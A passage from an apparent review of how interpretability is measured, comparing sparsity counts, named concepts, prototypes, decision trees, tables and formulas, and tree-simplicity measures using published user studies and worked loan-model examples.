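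The researchers had expected named chunks to save time, since a name replaces a long clause, but people took longer with them. The same group's earlier paper, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), had reported the same result. For that study, they recruited 600 people, kept 452, and used only the verification task. Named chunks added 15 seconds in the recipe domain and 12 in the clinical one.

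Narayanan and colleagues suggest that this is partly because every name adds a line for its definition. In their study, each extra line added between 3 and 4 seconds and the decision sets had three chunks on average, so the extra lines could account for most of the delay. This explanation fits the 2019 study less well, because each line added only about one second there. Lage and colleagues offer two other explanations. Definitions may make a decision set harder to scan, or people may prefer to find the answer in one long line instead of two short ones.

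The names may also have hindered participants. In one example from the 2018 study, an alien that is checking the news or coughing counts as "windy". CIA is a useful chunk because people already know it, but participants would have to learn this meaning of "windy" for a single question. The experiments deliberately excluded prior knowledge, which also removed the main benefit that Miller's argument would predict. Lage and colleagues cite a study by Schmid and others (2016) in which intermediate concepts that people recognised did sometimes speed up simulation. They propose testing whether their own result persists when a concept is more familiar or the rules use it more often.

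The two studies also differ on how much new concepts (chunks) matter compared with length. In 2018, going from 2 lines to 10 added about 30 seconds in the recipe domain and 26 in the clinical one, while going from one chunk to five added about 34 and 18 seconds, respectively. Length therefore slowed people about as much as chunks did. Repeated terms mattered less in both studies, although they had a significant effect in the 2018 recipe domain.

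That last result matters for the decision sets of Lakkaraju and colleagues, whose method rewards rules that do not overlap. Lage and colleagues treat this as roughly a penalty on repeated terms, and they argue that researchers should put more effort into length and how a model introduces new concepts. On this evidence, penalizing overlap is a poor way to save readers time, but it may still be useful because it reduces the number of cases that satisfy two conflicting rules.

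### Hiding twelve fields in one feature

If researchers penalise only the number of features, an algorithm or a hurried analyst can lower the count without simplifying anything. Suppose a lender records twelve fields about each applicant and refuses anyone for whom

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{12}x_{12} > 10.$$

All twelve weights are non-zero, so the model has an L0 of 12. The lender then calls the left-hand side the applicant's "risk score", R, stores it as a new column in the database and retrains the model. The new model, "refuse if R > 10", makes the same decision for every applicant as before, but uses only one feature, one term and one weight. As a decision tree, it has one test and two leaves, which is the smallest a tree can be without giving every applicant the same decision.

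The trick works even if R isn't a weighted sum. If R were the output of a neural network with a million parameters, the count would still be one.

An obvious repair is to count the definition too. The risk-score model then has one term in its rule and twelve in its definition, thirteen in all, which is one more than the formula it replaced. In general, a combination of m terms that occurs k times in a model takes up km terms if the author writes it out each time, and m + k if the author defines it once and then uses the name. Naming makes the model shorter only when

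$$(k-1)(m-1) > 1.$$

If a count of terms includes definitions, naming a concept that occurs once never lowers the total, however long its definition. Naming a three-term concept that occurs three times does, because three uses of the name and a three-term definition replace nine terms. The total therefore falls only when names are reused, but this count would still not have predicted the results of the chunk experiments. Each named chunk in the 2019 study occurred twice, so the total for a two-term chunk would be four with or without a name, yet participants were 8 to 13 seconds slower with names.

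Counting the whole definition can also overstate how complex an explanation is for its reader. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that the units of an explanation may be derived features that mean something to an expert, such as "neurological disorder" for a collection of diseases. A doctor who reads that term doesn't need to go through the list. A lender's staff wouldn't know a newly fitted score that well, though they might after some years of use.

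The right count also depends on what the person has to do. A loan officer who receives the finished score can simulate the model with one comparison, and for that task a count of one is about right. But if a rejected applicant asks whether an extra £5,000 of income would have made a difference, the officer has to look up how the score is defined and find the weight on income. The score also doesn't reduce typing errors, since a clerk still has to enter twelve fields.

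A sensible practice would be to report both the number of parts in the model as written and the number after expanding every definition into terms the intended users already know. For the risk score, these numbers are 1 and 12. A large gap shows that much of the model's complexity is in the definitions of its features.

The small loan models that Rudin and colleagues describe also have such a gap, but they split the calculation into steps. Twelve fields in four groups of three need twelve terms for the group scores and four more to combine them, sixteen in total. A reader handles at most four terms at a time, whereas the single risk score puts all twelve into one sum. Doshi-Velez and Kim list this kind of structure as a separate factor, on the grounds that rules and hierarchies can limit how much a person must process at one time. Participants in the work on named chunks had this structure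 and were slower, which is a reason to test the claim before relying on it.

### Features and prototypes

Some models compare each new case with a few stored examples, or *prototypes*, instead of using rules or weights. They predict whatever happened in the most similar example. Rudin and colleagues recommend comparisons of this general kind for images, where a few pixels would explain nothing.

A lender could keep three past applicants as prototypes, each with eight recorded features, and give every new applicant the same decision as the closest match. Another lender could use a linear score with three features. Both could claim a sparsity of three, but the first model uses 24 values and a rule for measuring similarity. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that a prototype can hold much more information than a feature, and they leave open whether people can handle as many prototypes as features. Counting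 values is not a fair comparison either, because an officer may remember a past applicant as one familiar case, and the count would then overstate the burden.

Researchers can use response times to convert between units, but the conversion rate varies between studies. In the 2019 experiments, a new chunk added as many seconds as five or six extra lines, so a researcher could penalize a chunk five or six times as heavily as a line. In the 2018 experiments, a chunk added only about as much time as two lines in the recipe domain and less than one and a half in the clinical one. If the rate varies this much between two studies of decision sets by the same group, a general rate for converting prototypes into features seems unlikely. Researchers can use the number of prototypes to rank prototype models, but to compare a prototype model with a linear one, they need to give people the same task with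 both and measure their speed and accuracy.

### Sparse models and sparse explanations

All the counts so far could apply to the whole model or only to the parts that produce one prediction. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, argue for counting only those parts, since people care about the decisions made about themselves. They describe someone who applies for a large loan and has no credit history. The model may use many features, but if the lack of credit history outweighs everything in the applicant's favour, the explanation needs only that feature.

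Their measure, the *sparse explanation value*, compares the applicant x with a typical case x̃, such as the average of the population. One version starts from the typical case and asks how few of the applicant's own values are enough to produce the refusal:

$$\text{SEV}^+ = \min_{b \in \{0,1\}^p} \|b\|_0 \quad \text{such that} \quad f\big(b \odot x + (1-b) \odot \tilde{x}\big) = \text{refuse}.$$

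Here p is the number of features, and b marks which of them take the applicant's value (1) and which keep the typical one (0). The other version, SEV⁻, starts from the applicant and counts how many values must change to the typical ones to reverse the refusal.

The lender's linear score from the first section, for example, takes income in tens of thousands of pounds, subtracts 2 for each missed payment and approves anyone with at least 2. Suppose the typical applicant earns £35,000 and has missed no payments, for a score of 3.5. An applicant with the same income and one missed payment scores 1.5. The missed payment alone accounts for the refusal, so both versions equal 1. If the lender added small weights for the other six features, the model's L0 would rise from 2 to 8, but the explanation might well stay the same.

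Sun and colleagues found that such cases were common. They trained logistic regressions to predict people's income level. With a penalty that pushes weights to zero, 87.9% of the weights were zero and explanations needed 1.95 features on average, as measured by SEV⁺. With a penalty that only shrinks weights, almost none were zero and the average was 2.30. When they trained the model to lower SEV⁺ directly, every explanation needed just one feature, even though no weights were zero.

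SEV⁺ is also a proxy, and a training algorithm can lower it without making the model's reasons any simpler. If the typical applicant is only just on the right side of the threshold, almost any unfavourable fact will change the decision. In the formula that Sun and colleagues derive for linear models, the region of cases that need two or more features shrinks as the typical case's score approaches the threshold. They add a penalty to keep the typical case on the correct side by a small margin, but this still leaves it close to the threshold. A short explanation of this kind also does not let anyone simulate the model. The applicant learns that a missed payment was enough to change the decision, but not how the other features would combine for somebody else.

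A comparison from robotics shows the opposite case, in which a model has many zero weights but its individual predictions still depend on many parts. In *ConceptTree*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose a robot arm's next action, or skill, from camera images. A neural network turned each image into concepts such as "microwave door open", and either a decision tree or a sparse linear classifier chose the skill from the same concepts.

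| Robot's task | Tests per prediction in the tree | Tests in the whole tree | Non-zero weights in the linear model | Non-zero weights per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing fruit and snacks | 3.2 | 8.0 | 143.0 | 15.7 |
| Heating bread | 3.8 | 12.6 | 95.6 | 19.0 |
| Preparing cola | 4.1 | 17.6 | 119.2 | 17.3 |
| Brewing coffee | 5.8 | 55.4 | 152.2 | 18.7 |

The coffee task is the best example. It has 8 skills and 21 concepts, and the classifier apparently used each concept from both the current and the previous step, which makes 336 possible weights. More than half were zero, but the score for any one skill still depended on about 19 nonzero weights, and explaining why the robot chose that skill over another would require comparing two such scores. The decision tree had 55 tests, but a typical choice went through only six.

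The result was similar for storing fruit and snacks, where more than half of the possible weights were zero but each skill still depended on about 16. The cola and bread tasks are weaker evidence against sparse linear models, because the classifier kept about 61% of its possible weights for cola and 87% for bread. The comparison also favours the tree because it counts only the tests along one path, but counts every non-zero weight for a skill, including weights on concepts that are absent from the scene and add almost nothing to the score. By a measure like SEV⁻, one or two concepts might be enough to change the linear model's choice as well. The tree chose skills more accurately on three of the four tasks, but Wen and colleagues compared the two explanations only by their complexity counts and did not ask the robot's operators to work out its next move from either six tests or 19 weights.

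## Deciding whether a decision tree is the right form

The comparison of robot controllers favoured the tree on counts alone. Researchers who call trees interpretable often rely on similar evidence or cite *Comprehensible classification models* (Freitas, 2014), a position paper that argues from the structure of the models rather than from its own experiment. Other researchers have compared trees with rules, tables and formulas by testing people, and their results support a narrower claim.

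### What Freitas argues

Freitas discusses five forms: trees, rules, decision tables, nearest-neighbour models (which predict from the most similar past cases) and Bayesian network classifiers (which combine probabilities). *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, by Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, summarises his arguments for and against trees. The arguments in favour are that a tree has a graphical layout and a hierarchy, usually leaves some features out, and has branches that a reader can follow independently of each other.

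One drawback of the same structure is that a path can include a test that makes no difference to its prediction. The lender approves anyone who earns more than £40,000, but for an applicant on £50,000 the tree still tests for missed payments first.

A tree may also have to repeat tests. Suppose the lender approves anyone who has either a high income and a clean record or large savings and little debt. Two rules with two conditions each, plus a default of refusal, cover this policy. A tree that starts with income has to test savings and debt in two places, once for applicants with a low income and again for those with a high income but no clean record. The smallest tree for this policy has six tests and seven leaves. Freitas's remedy is to convert the tree into rules, which an algorithm can then shorten one at a time.

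He also observes that trees use yes/no logic, while some users may prefer the probabilities of a model such as naïve Bayes, which treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence. The loan tree refuses an applicant with a missed payment and £39,900 but approves one with £40,100, and the drawing doesn't show that both were close calls.

These are reasons to expect trees to be easy or hard to use, but they don't show how many people can use a tree or whether the same people would do better with a different form.

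### Opinions about trees and rules

In the survey discussed earlier, Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked students to compare models from several tree and rule algorithms, then ranked the models with the analytic hierarchy process, which turns pairwise judgements into scores. If someone rates model A three times as understandable as B, and B twice as understandable as C, the scores are in the ratio 6:2:1. Real judgements are rarely so consistent, so the method computes the scores that best fit them.

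The students found trees more understandable than rules. This is the most direct support for the usual claim, but it only shows the students' opinions. A student could prefer a tree because the drawing looks orderly and still misread it.

Later papers have cited Allahyari and Lavesson's survey as evidence both that larger models are less understandable and that they can be more understandable. Allahyari and Lavesson report a negative correlation between complexity and understandability for at least one of their two data sets, so the students preferred smaller models there. Fürnkranz and colleagues report the opposite for topics the students knew. Both citations are therefore partly right, but neither gives a general result about size.

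If understandability falls as models grow, that is a reason to prefer small models. This negative correlation does not follow from Elomaa's remark about overly simple accounts, although Piltaver and colleagues cite it just after the remark as if it did.

They also point out that the trees in the survey were simple and were probably rated lower because they disagreed with what the students already knew. If so, the ratings reflect both a tree's size and whether its content seems right. A student who knows that lenders look at debt may dislike a two-test tree that ignores it, and may like a larger tree only because it includes debt. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to vary size while keeping the content equally believable.

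### Tables did better than trees

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) recorded the accuracy, speed and confidence of business students solving problems with decision tables, binary trees, propositional rules and oblique rules. A propositional rule tests one feature at a time, as in the lender's decision set. An oblique rule tests a weighted combination of features, like the lender's linear score.

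A decision table lists the possible combinations of conditions with the decision for each. The loan tree becomes:

| Missed payment in the past year? | Income above £40,000? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | Approve |
| Yes | No | Refuse |

This is a *single-hit* table, meaning every applicant matches exactly one line. The students did best with single-hit tables on all three measures, and afterwards they also voted tables the easiest form to use.

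The students found it much harder to answer logical questions about a model, such as whether it supports a general statement, than to classify a new case. Larger models made the students slower, less accurate and less confident. In the 2019 experiments on decision sets, complexity only slowed people down.

Huysmans and colleagues found only limited support for *cognitive fit*, the idea that different forms suit different tasks, with a tree best for classifying a single case and a table best for checking a general claim.

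The result for tables complicates the use of tree form as a proxy, because a tree and a table can represent the same model. The loan table has one line for each leaf of the loan tree and makes the same decisions. Restricting the search to trees limits which predictions the model can make, but a lender could still train a tree and show its staff a table. On this evidence, the staff might answer faster and make fewer mistakes with the table.

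Converting a tree to a table works less well when the tree tests different features in different branches. If it tests savings and debt for applicants with a clean record, and income and job history for the rest, the table needs a column for each of the five features, and each row has two irrelevant columns. With twenty features spread over many branches, the table would be mostly blank. A tree might work better in that case, but someone would have to test that.

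### Trees against formulas

Trees, tables and rules all work by testing conditions. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) compared trees with two models that do arithmetic instead: logistic regression and a small neural network. Logistic regression calculates a weighted sum of the features and converts it into a probability. The neural network calculates several weighted sums and feeds the results into further sums.

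The researchers recruited 1,000 people with at least a high school education through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. They analysed the answers of 930 who passed a simple addition check and said at the end that they had really tried. Everyone used all three kinds of model, in random order. The inputs were numbers with names like *a* and *b*, so prior knowledge was no help.

For each model, participants first worked out the output for a given input (simulation). The researchers then slightly changed one number in the input and asked for the new output (a what-if question). They chose the cases so that random guessing would be right half the time on each question, and assuming the output was unchanged would be right half the time on the what-if question. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 930.

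| Model | Simulation | What-if question | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Participants did significantly better with decision trees than with logistic regression or the neural network on both the simulation and what-if questions. They also did better with logistic regression than with the neural network on the what-if question, but the difference in simulation was not significant. On the what-if question for the neural network, participants as a group did not do significantly better than chance.

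These percentages flatter all three models, because people who are lost still get half the answers right. If a share *k* of participants can work out the answer and everyone else guesses, the share of correct answers is

$$c = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2c - 1.$$

On that assumption, about 54% of participants could really simulate the tree, compared with 27% for the logistic regression and 20% for the neural network. The tree's lead looks larger this way, but nearly half of the participants still could not simulate it. Slack and colleagues describe their tasks as a lower bound, meaning that nobody should call a model interpretable if people fail these tasks with it.

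The comparison isn't purely one of form, since participants saw the tree as a flow chart and the two other models as worksheets. For logistic regression, they multiplied each input by a decimal weight, added up the results, added a constant to get a total *t*, and then calculated

$$\frac{1}{1 + 2.7^{-t}}.$$

The instructions suggested typing this last formula into Google and answering yes if the result was above 0.5. But the result is above 0.5 exactly when *t* is positive, so participants could have skipped this step and checked the sign of the total. The sample worksheet in the paper also has a line for a feature with a weight of zero. A fairer version would have dropped the formula and that line, and rounded the weights, as in the apartment experiments. People might still have done better with the tree, but probably by less.

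The what-if questions are also hard to compare. For the logistic regression and the neural network, participants saw their earlier calculations but got no blank worksheet for new ones. Participants with a tree could follow it again from the top. Slack and colleagues infer from the shorter response times that people reasoned about the change instead of redoing the calculation. That is plausible for the worksheets, but with a tree, people could also answer quickly by following it again.

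To compare different kinds of model, the researchers proposed a proxy based on the number of operations a computer performs to make one prediction. In their example tree, an input that reaches a leaf after five tests takes 17 operations, and one that reaches a leaf after ten takes 32. People took longer as the count rose. For trees, they also made more mistakes, but accuracy showed no clear trend for the other two models.

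People consistently failed on the largest neural networks, which took more than 100 operations, and some spent over half an hour on a single one. The networks all took more operations than the logistic regressions did, and no tree took as many as the largest networks. People might also have failed on a logistic regression with fifty features, so the experiment can't show whether they failed because of the form or the amount of work.

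### How far the results carry

These studies used small models, so they are not evidence about a tree with hundreds of leaves. Slack and colleagues used data with two, three or five features, and dropped a planned ten-feature set after seeing how long people took in pilot studies. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016) compares trees only with other trees, so it can help a researcher choose among trees but not decide between a tree and another form.

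The participants were students or people recruited online. Piltaver and colleagues noted that the two earlier studies had tested only uniform groups of students, and proposed adding data mining experts. Adding those experts would still leave out the people who use such models at work. A credit analyst who regularly adds up points may well find a scoring formula easier than a flow chart. Kononenko's medical experts, for instance, preferred a list of weights to a tree's rules.

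Using an unfamiliar subject makes an experiment cleaner, because participants can rely only on the model. At work, though, the meaning of a feature may matter more than the model's form. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) contrasts a loan refused for "insufficient income" with one refused for "low character". A tree that tests "character below 3" has the same shape as one that tests income, but an applicant could follow its branches without learning what to change. The paper develops a questionnaire that measures how well people understand individual features, and recommends choosing features that are understandable as well as relevant. An experiment that calls every feature *a* or *b* cannot measure the effect of a feature's meaning.

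How a tree is drawn may also matter. Piltaver and colleagues wrote that others had stressed the importance of visualisation but that empirical studies were missing. In one task of the survey they designed, people compare the same tree in two styles, such as plain text and a diagram. This would test how much of the tree's advantage comes from the drawing, which a comparison between a drawn tree and an arithmetic worksheet does not test.

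Trees can also be used to train people who will later make decisions without looking at the model. Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues, in *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, used trees to teach people to recognise cases of suspected cancer that need further testing. More rules teach people more but can overload them, so the researchers looked for the most useful subset. They found that a tree's characteristics correlated with how well people understood it. A form that works well on a printed page might work badly for people who have to remember the rules.

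### Where trees fit badly

Trees suit decisions in which a few thresholds matter and the next question depends on the last answer. They are clumsy when many factors each contribute a little. Suppose the lender checks five warning signs and refuses anyone who has at least three. A clerk can apply this by counting. A tree has to keep track of the count through its branches, so it needs a separate place for every order in which the answers can come:

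$$\text{leaves} = \binom{6}{3} = 20.$$

With nine signs and a limit of five, the smallest tree has 252 leaves, although each applicant faces at most nine tests. A reader would struggle to work out from the leaves that the lender only counts the signs and checks whether the count reaches five.

The experiment by Slack and colleagues gives limited evidence of how much this matters for single predictions. They rotated three of their four data sets so that the boundary between the two outcomes no longer lined up with the features. Logistic regression classified every test case correctly, so a weighted sum was enough. A tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate a slanted boundary with a series of steps. People still did better with the trees, though the published totals combine all four data sets and don't show whether the lead was smaller on the rotated ones. To follow one prediction,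 a reader needs only the tests along one path through the tree. An auditor who wants to describe the whole boundary would probably prefer the formula.

Smooth relationships cause a similar problem, because an ordinary tree predicts one fixed value at each leaf. The two-feature apartment model, for example, adds $1,000 for each square foot. To stay within $50,000 of its predictions for apartments between 500 and 1,500 square feet, a tree needs ten leaves for any given number of bathrooms, and thirty if apartments can have one, two or three. If an owner added ten square feet, the tree's predicted price would either stay the same or jump by $100,000. The model's formula has two weights and a constant, and it gives the $10,000 increase directly.

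Researchers can shrink such trees by allowing oblique tests, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. The lender's linear score then becomes a tree with one test and two leaves, but the reader still has to do the same arithmetic, and the number of leaves doesn't reflect it.

When a decision tree classifies images by testing pixels, its tests have no clear meaning. A tree could test whether the pixel in row 40, column 112 is brighter than some value, and a person could answer every such question correctly without knowing why the tree classified the image as a cat. Moving the camera slightly could also send the same scene down a different path through the tree. Wen and colleagues avoided this in their robot trees by testing named concepts instead of pixels, but such a tree does not show how the neural network recognised a concept in the image.

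## Choosing how to measure the simplicity of a tree

Once a researcher has settled on a decision tree, the training algorithm still needs a way to tell which of two trees is simpler. There are at least six measures to choose from. Leaf count, node count (tests and leaves together) and depth (the longest path from the root to a leaf) have already come up. The other three are:

- *Branching factor*: the number of branches that leave a test, which is two for a yes/no question.
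- *Question depth*: the depth of the deepest leaf that a person has to reach to answer a particular question about the tree.
- *Average path length*: the number of tests that the tree applies to a case, averaged over a set of data.

Leaf count, node count, depth and branching factor depend only on the tree's structure. Question depth also depends on the question asked, and average path length also depends on the cases being classified.

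Suppose a lender has two trees with yes/no tests. Tree A puts every applicant through two tests, so it has four leaves at depth 2. Tree B has leaves at depths 1, 2, 3 and 3, where 70%, 20%, 5% and 5% of applicants end up. B's average path length is

$$0.70 \times 1 + 0.20 \times 2 + 0.05 \times 3 + 0.05 \times 3 = 1.4.$$

| Measure | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf count | 4 | 4 |
| Node count | 7 | 7 |
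| Depth | 2 | 3 |
| Branching factor | 2 | 2 |
| Question depth when classifying one applicant | 2 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Average path length | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The trees tie on leaf count, A is simpler by depth, and B is simpler by average path length. A clerk who processes 100 applications by hand would carry out 200 tests with A and about 140 with B, even though one applicant in ten needs one more test with B than with A. An auditor who has to read the whole tree gains little from B's short first path, because both trees have four leaves to check.

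Average path length can change while the tree stays the same. If the mix of applicants shifted so that a quarter of them ended at each leaf, B's average would rise to 2.25, and A's would still be 2. Anyone who chooses a tree by this measure should therefore calculate it on the kind of cases people will handle.

### Testing the measures on people

*What makes classification trees comprehensible* reports an online survey that Piltaver and colleagues designed to find out which properties make a tree hard to use. All 98 questions concerned trees that sort animals into seven classes, such as mammals and reptiles, by attributes like hair, fins and number of legs. The 69 respondents were researchers at a Slovenian institute and staff and students at a Croatian university. All 69 did the first task, but only 52 did the rest: 26 students who had taken a course in data mining, 19 experts with doctorates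 in it, and 7 other IT specialists.

| Task | What respondents did | Questions | Mean time | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Worked out an animal's class from a table of its attributes | 30 | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
| Explain | Said which attributes would have to change, stay the same or not matter for the animal to land in another class | 18 | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
| Validate | Checked whether the tree agreed with a statement about a class | 23 | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
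| Discover | Found a property that is unusual for a class, such as laying eggs for a mammal | 8 | 25.9 s | 72.8% |
| Rate | Graded how comprehensible a tree was | 11 | – | – |
| Compare | Said which of two trees was more comprehensible | 8 | – | – |

The researchers varied leaf count, branching factor and question depth one at a time, and compared each person's answers across trees. Question depth had the strongest influence. In the classify task, which tests simulatability, raising it by one step made people significantly slower in 13 of 18 comparisons, and people rated the deeper question significantly harder in 16 of 18. More leaves also slowed people down, but mainly when the answer lay deep in the tree, presumably because someone who reaches an answer after one test never has to look at the other branches. In the validate and discover tasks, where people had to search more of the tree,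 leaf count came closer to question depth in importance.

In the explain task, deeper questions took longer partly because respondents had to click once for each level of depth. The classify task took one click at any depth, so its results are better evidence of whether deeper questions are harder to think through.

Neither question depth nor leaf count had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The researchers chose animals as the subject because everyone knows something about them, which may have helped keep accuracy high. A respondent who reads that an animal has hair and gives milk can answer "mammal" without following the tree. Lage and colleagues invented aliens for their decision-set experiments to rule out this kind of shortcut.

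When a statement in the validate task was negative, people took longer, made more mistakes and found the question harder. Negation had a larger effect than question depth, leaf count or branching factor, but none of the six measures accounts for it.

The experts did better than the students in three of the four timed tasks and equally well in the fourth, validating. When classifying, the experts were right 99% of the time, and the students made about three times as many mistakes. The gap was wider for explaining (96% against 83%) and discovering (89% against 64%). These were experts in data mining, so the gap probably reflects practice with trees more than knowledge of animals. Researchers who limit tree size to what they themselves find comfortable may therefore set the limit too high for the people who will use the tree.

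In the compare task, respondents saw two trees side by side and rated their preference from −3 to 3, where 3 meant that one tree was much more comprehensible than the other.

| Preferred version | Alternative | Average preference |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn tree | Plain text | 2.31 |
| 4 leaves | 10 leaves | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names | Meaningless names | 1.54 |
| Colour-coded drawing | Plainer drawing from another program | 1.1 |
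| Shallow branches on the left, deep ones on the right | Random order | 0.56 |

Removing the meaningful names of attributes and classes mattered nearly as much to respondents as going from four leaves to ten, but none of the six measures takes attribute names into account. Each figure is based on respondents' opinions of a single pair of trees. Respondents were also used to the colour-coded style, because the survey had used it in all the earlier tasks.

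Respondents disagreed about branching factor. When they compared a binary tree with nine leaves to a version with three branches per test, 42% saw at most a slight difference, and the others split evenly between the two. The researchers had built the three-way tests by combining attributes. One test, for example, separated land animals, aquatic animals that breathe and aquatic animals that do not. The three-way tree therefore had fewer levels but more complicated tests. The even split suggests that some people would accept more complicated tests to get fewer levels and others would not.

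### How well the measures match people's ratings

In the rate task, respondents graded 11 trees from 1 (very easy to comprehend) to 5 (very difficult). Each grade came with a description. "Very easy", for instance, meant that the respondent could remember the tree easily and explain it to someone else without looking at the figure. The researchers then correlated each measure with the average grades. With so few trees, the correlations are uncertain. The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation r from 11 observations is

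$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{11-3}}\right),$$

which gives the following ranges.

| Measure | Correlation with difficulty | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf count | 0.97 | 0.89 to 0.99 |
| Node count | 0.88 | 0.59 to 0.97 |
| Depth | 0.57 | −0.05 to 0.87 |
| Branching factor | 0.17 | −0.48 to 0.70 |

Leaf count did very well as a measure of simplicity. In binary trees, node count rises in step with leaf count, so the two measures can rank trees differently only when some tests have more than two branches. A nine-leaf tree has 17 nodes if every test has two branches and 13 if every test has three, and respondents disagreed about which was easier.

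The evidence against depth is much weaker than the gap between 0.97 and 0.57 suggests. The interval for depth runs from about −0.05 to 0.87, so the relationship could be almost absent or strong. The researchers concluded that depth has no important influence, partly because of a more direct comparison between two trees with nine leaves each but depths of 2 and 4. The average preference was only 0.15, and 35% of respondents saw no difference, but this comparison covers only one pair of trees. The intervals also assume that the 11 trees are a random sample, whereas the researchers built them as variations on a few designs, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

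No tree had an average grade as bad as "difficult to comprehend", and the researchers warn against generalising to large trees. The correlation is based on trees with ten or fewer leaves, so it is of little use to a lender choosing between a tree with 40 leaves and one with 60.

Leaf count can match the ratings best, even though question depth matters most for answering a single question, because the ratings concern whole trees. When someone classifies a case, question depth is the number of tests on that case's path, so average path length is the average question depth over all cases. The timed results support average path length as a proxy for how quickly people can simulate a tree. For remembering a tree or explaining it to a colleague, leaf count has better support.

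The researchers proposed two measures of their own that take the depth of every leaf into account:

$$c_1 = \sum_{l=1}^{n} w_l\, d_l, \qquad c_2 = \sum_{l=1}^{n} w_l \sum_{i \in \text{path}(l)} b_i.$$

Here n is the number of leaves, $d_l$ is the depth of leaf l, $b_i$ is the branching factor of test i on the way to that leaf, and $w_l$ is a weight that the user chooses. If every weight is 1, $c_1$ is 8 for tree A and 9 for tree B, so A looks simpler. If each weight is the share of cases that reach the leaf, $c_1$ is the average path length, which is 2.0 for A and 1.4 for B, so B looks simpler. With yes/no tests, $c_2$ is always twice $c_1$. This ratio doesn't hold for trees with multi-way tests, because a test with three branches counts as three in $c_2$ and one in $c_1$.

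With equal weights, $c_1$ had a correlation of 0.74 with the grades and $c_2$ had 0.90. Weighting the leaves by their share of cases raised the correlation for $c_2$ to 0.94. Leaf count did slightly better, at 0.97, but 11 trees are too few to distinguish the two with any confidence. The new measures are attractive because their weights can reflect what users care about. A hospital could give large weights to the leaves for dangerous conditions, so that a tree scores well if it identifies those conditions quickly.

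### Redundant tests and equivalent trees

All these measures describe a tree as drawn, but a path through the tree can include tests that its prediction doesn't require. Suppose a tree predicts "yes" only if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both true. It tests $x_1$ first, predicts "no" if $x_1$ is false, and otherwise tests $x_2$. When $x_1$ is true and $x_2$ is false, the path length is two, but the shortest sufficient reason for the "no" has only one condition, that $x_2$ is false.

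The loan tree's test for missed payments is an example of a redundant condition. Here $x_1$ means "missed a payment", $x_2$ means "earns £40,000 or less" and "yes" means "refuse". Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* that Izza and colleagues have studied such conditions.

A second tree for the same function tests $x_2$ first. It makes the same predictions and also has three leaves and a depth of two, but a case with $x_1$ true and $x_2$ false now needs only one test. Suppose $x_1$ is true for 90% of cases and $x_2$ for 20%. Every case takes the first test, and only those for which it is true take the second, so the average path length is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 with $x_1$ first and 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 with $x_2$ first. Park and colleagues cite work by McTavish and colleagues showing that trees with identical predictions can evaluate cases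 by different steps.

A third tree could test $x_2$ on both sides of $x_1$ and end in four leaves, three of them labeled "no". Its leaf count overstates the complexity of the function. A penalty on leaves would remove the useless test, but it would not distinguish between the two three-leaf trees. A researcher could use average path length to break the tie.

How much this matters depends on what people do with the tree. Someone who simulates it has to follow the tests as drawn, so the full path length fairly measures the work. But the tree could mislead someone who wants to know the reasons for a decision. For example, an auditor might see that the tree tests missed payments first and conclude that the lender cares most about them, even though the training algorithm could just as well have returned the equivalent tree that starts with income.

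Souza and colleagues, whose work Park and colleagues also describe, count the distinct features on a path instead of the tests. A path that tests whether income exceeds £40,000 and then whether it exceeds £60,000 has two tests but only one feature. This count helps when a tree tests the same feature repeatedly, but not with $x_1$ and $x_2$, because the redundant test uses a different feature.

### Making each test do more

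If people answer faster when they pass through fewer tests, one way to simplify a tree is to make each test more powerful. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (Upadhya and Cohen, 2025) replaces the single threshold in each test with a *shape function*, which can divide one feature's values into many intervals and send each left or right. For example, a lender could use one test to send loans below £2,000 or above £50,000 down one branch and everything in between down the other, while an ordinary tree would need two. In a toy example from the paper, an ordinary tree needs six tests and a depth of four, and a shape-function tree does the same job with two tests and a depth of two.

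For each feature, their training algorithm fits a small ordinary tree to that feature alone, which cuts its values into intervals. It then assigns the intervals to branches to separate the outcomes as well as possible, and keeps the feature that does this best. Each test in the finished tree therefore contains a small tree of its own, and the node count excludes everything inside it.

Upadhya and Cohen also prove that an ordinary tree can need arbitrarily many more tests than a shape-function tree. Their proof uses a feature whose values form stripes, with the outcome switching from one stripe to the next. An ordinary tree needs more tests as the number of stripes grows, but the shape-function tree does not. A reader of the shape-function tree still has to find which stripe a value falls in. The theorem shows that shape functions are more expressive, but also that node count can fall greatly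 without the rule becoming simpler, as in the earlier example where the lender's risk score combined twelve fields into one feature.

The savings were smaller on real data. Upadhya and Cohen compared the methods on 26 datasets, and one of the baselines was CART, a standard algorithm that builds a tree one test at a time.

| Maximum depth | CART | Shape functions, two branches | Shape functions, up to three branches |
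|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81.6% | 82.5% | 84.6% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 83.7% | 85.9% |
| 5 | 84.0% | 84.9% | 87.3% |
| 6 | 85.1% | 86.2% | 87.8% |

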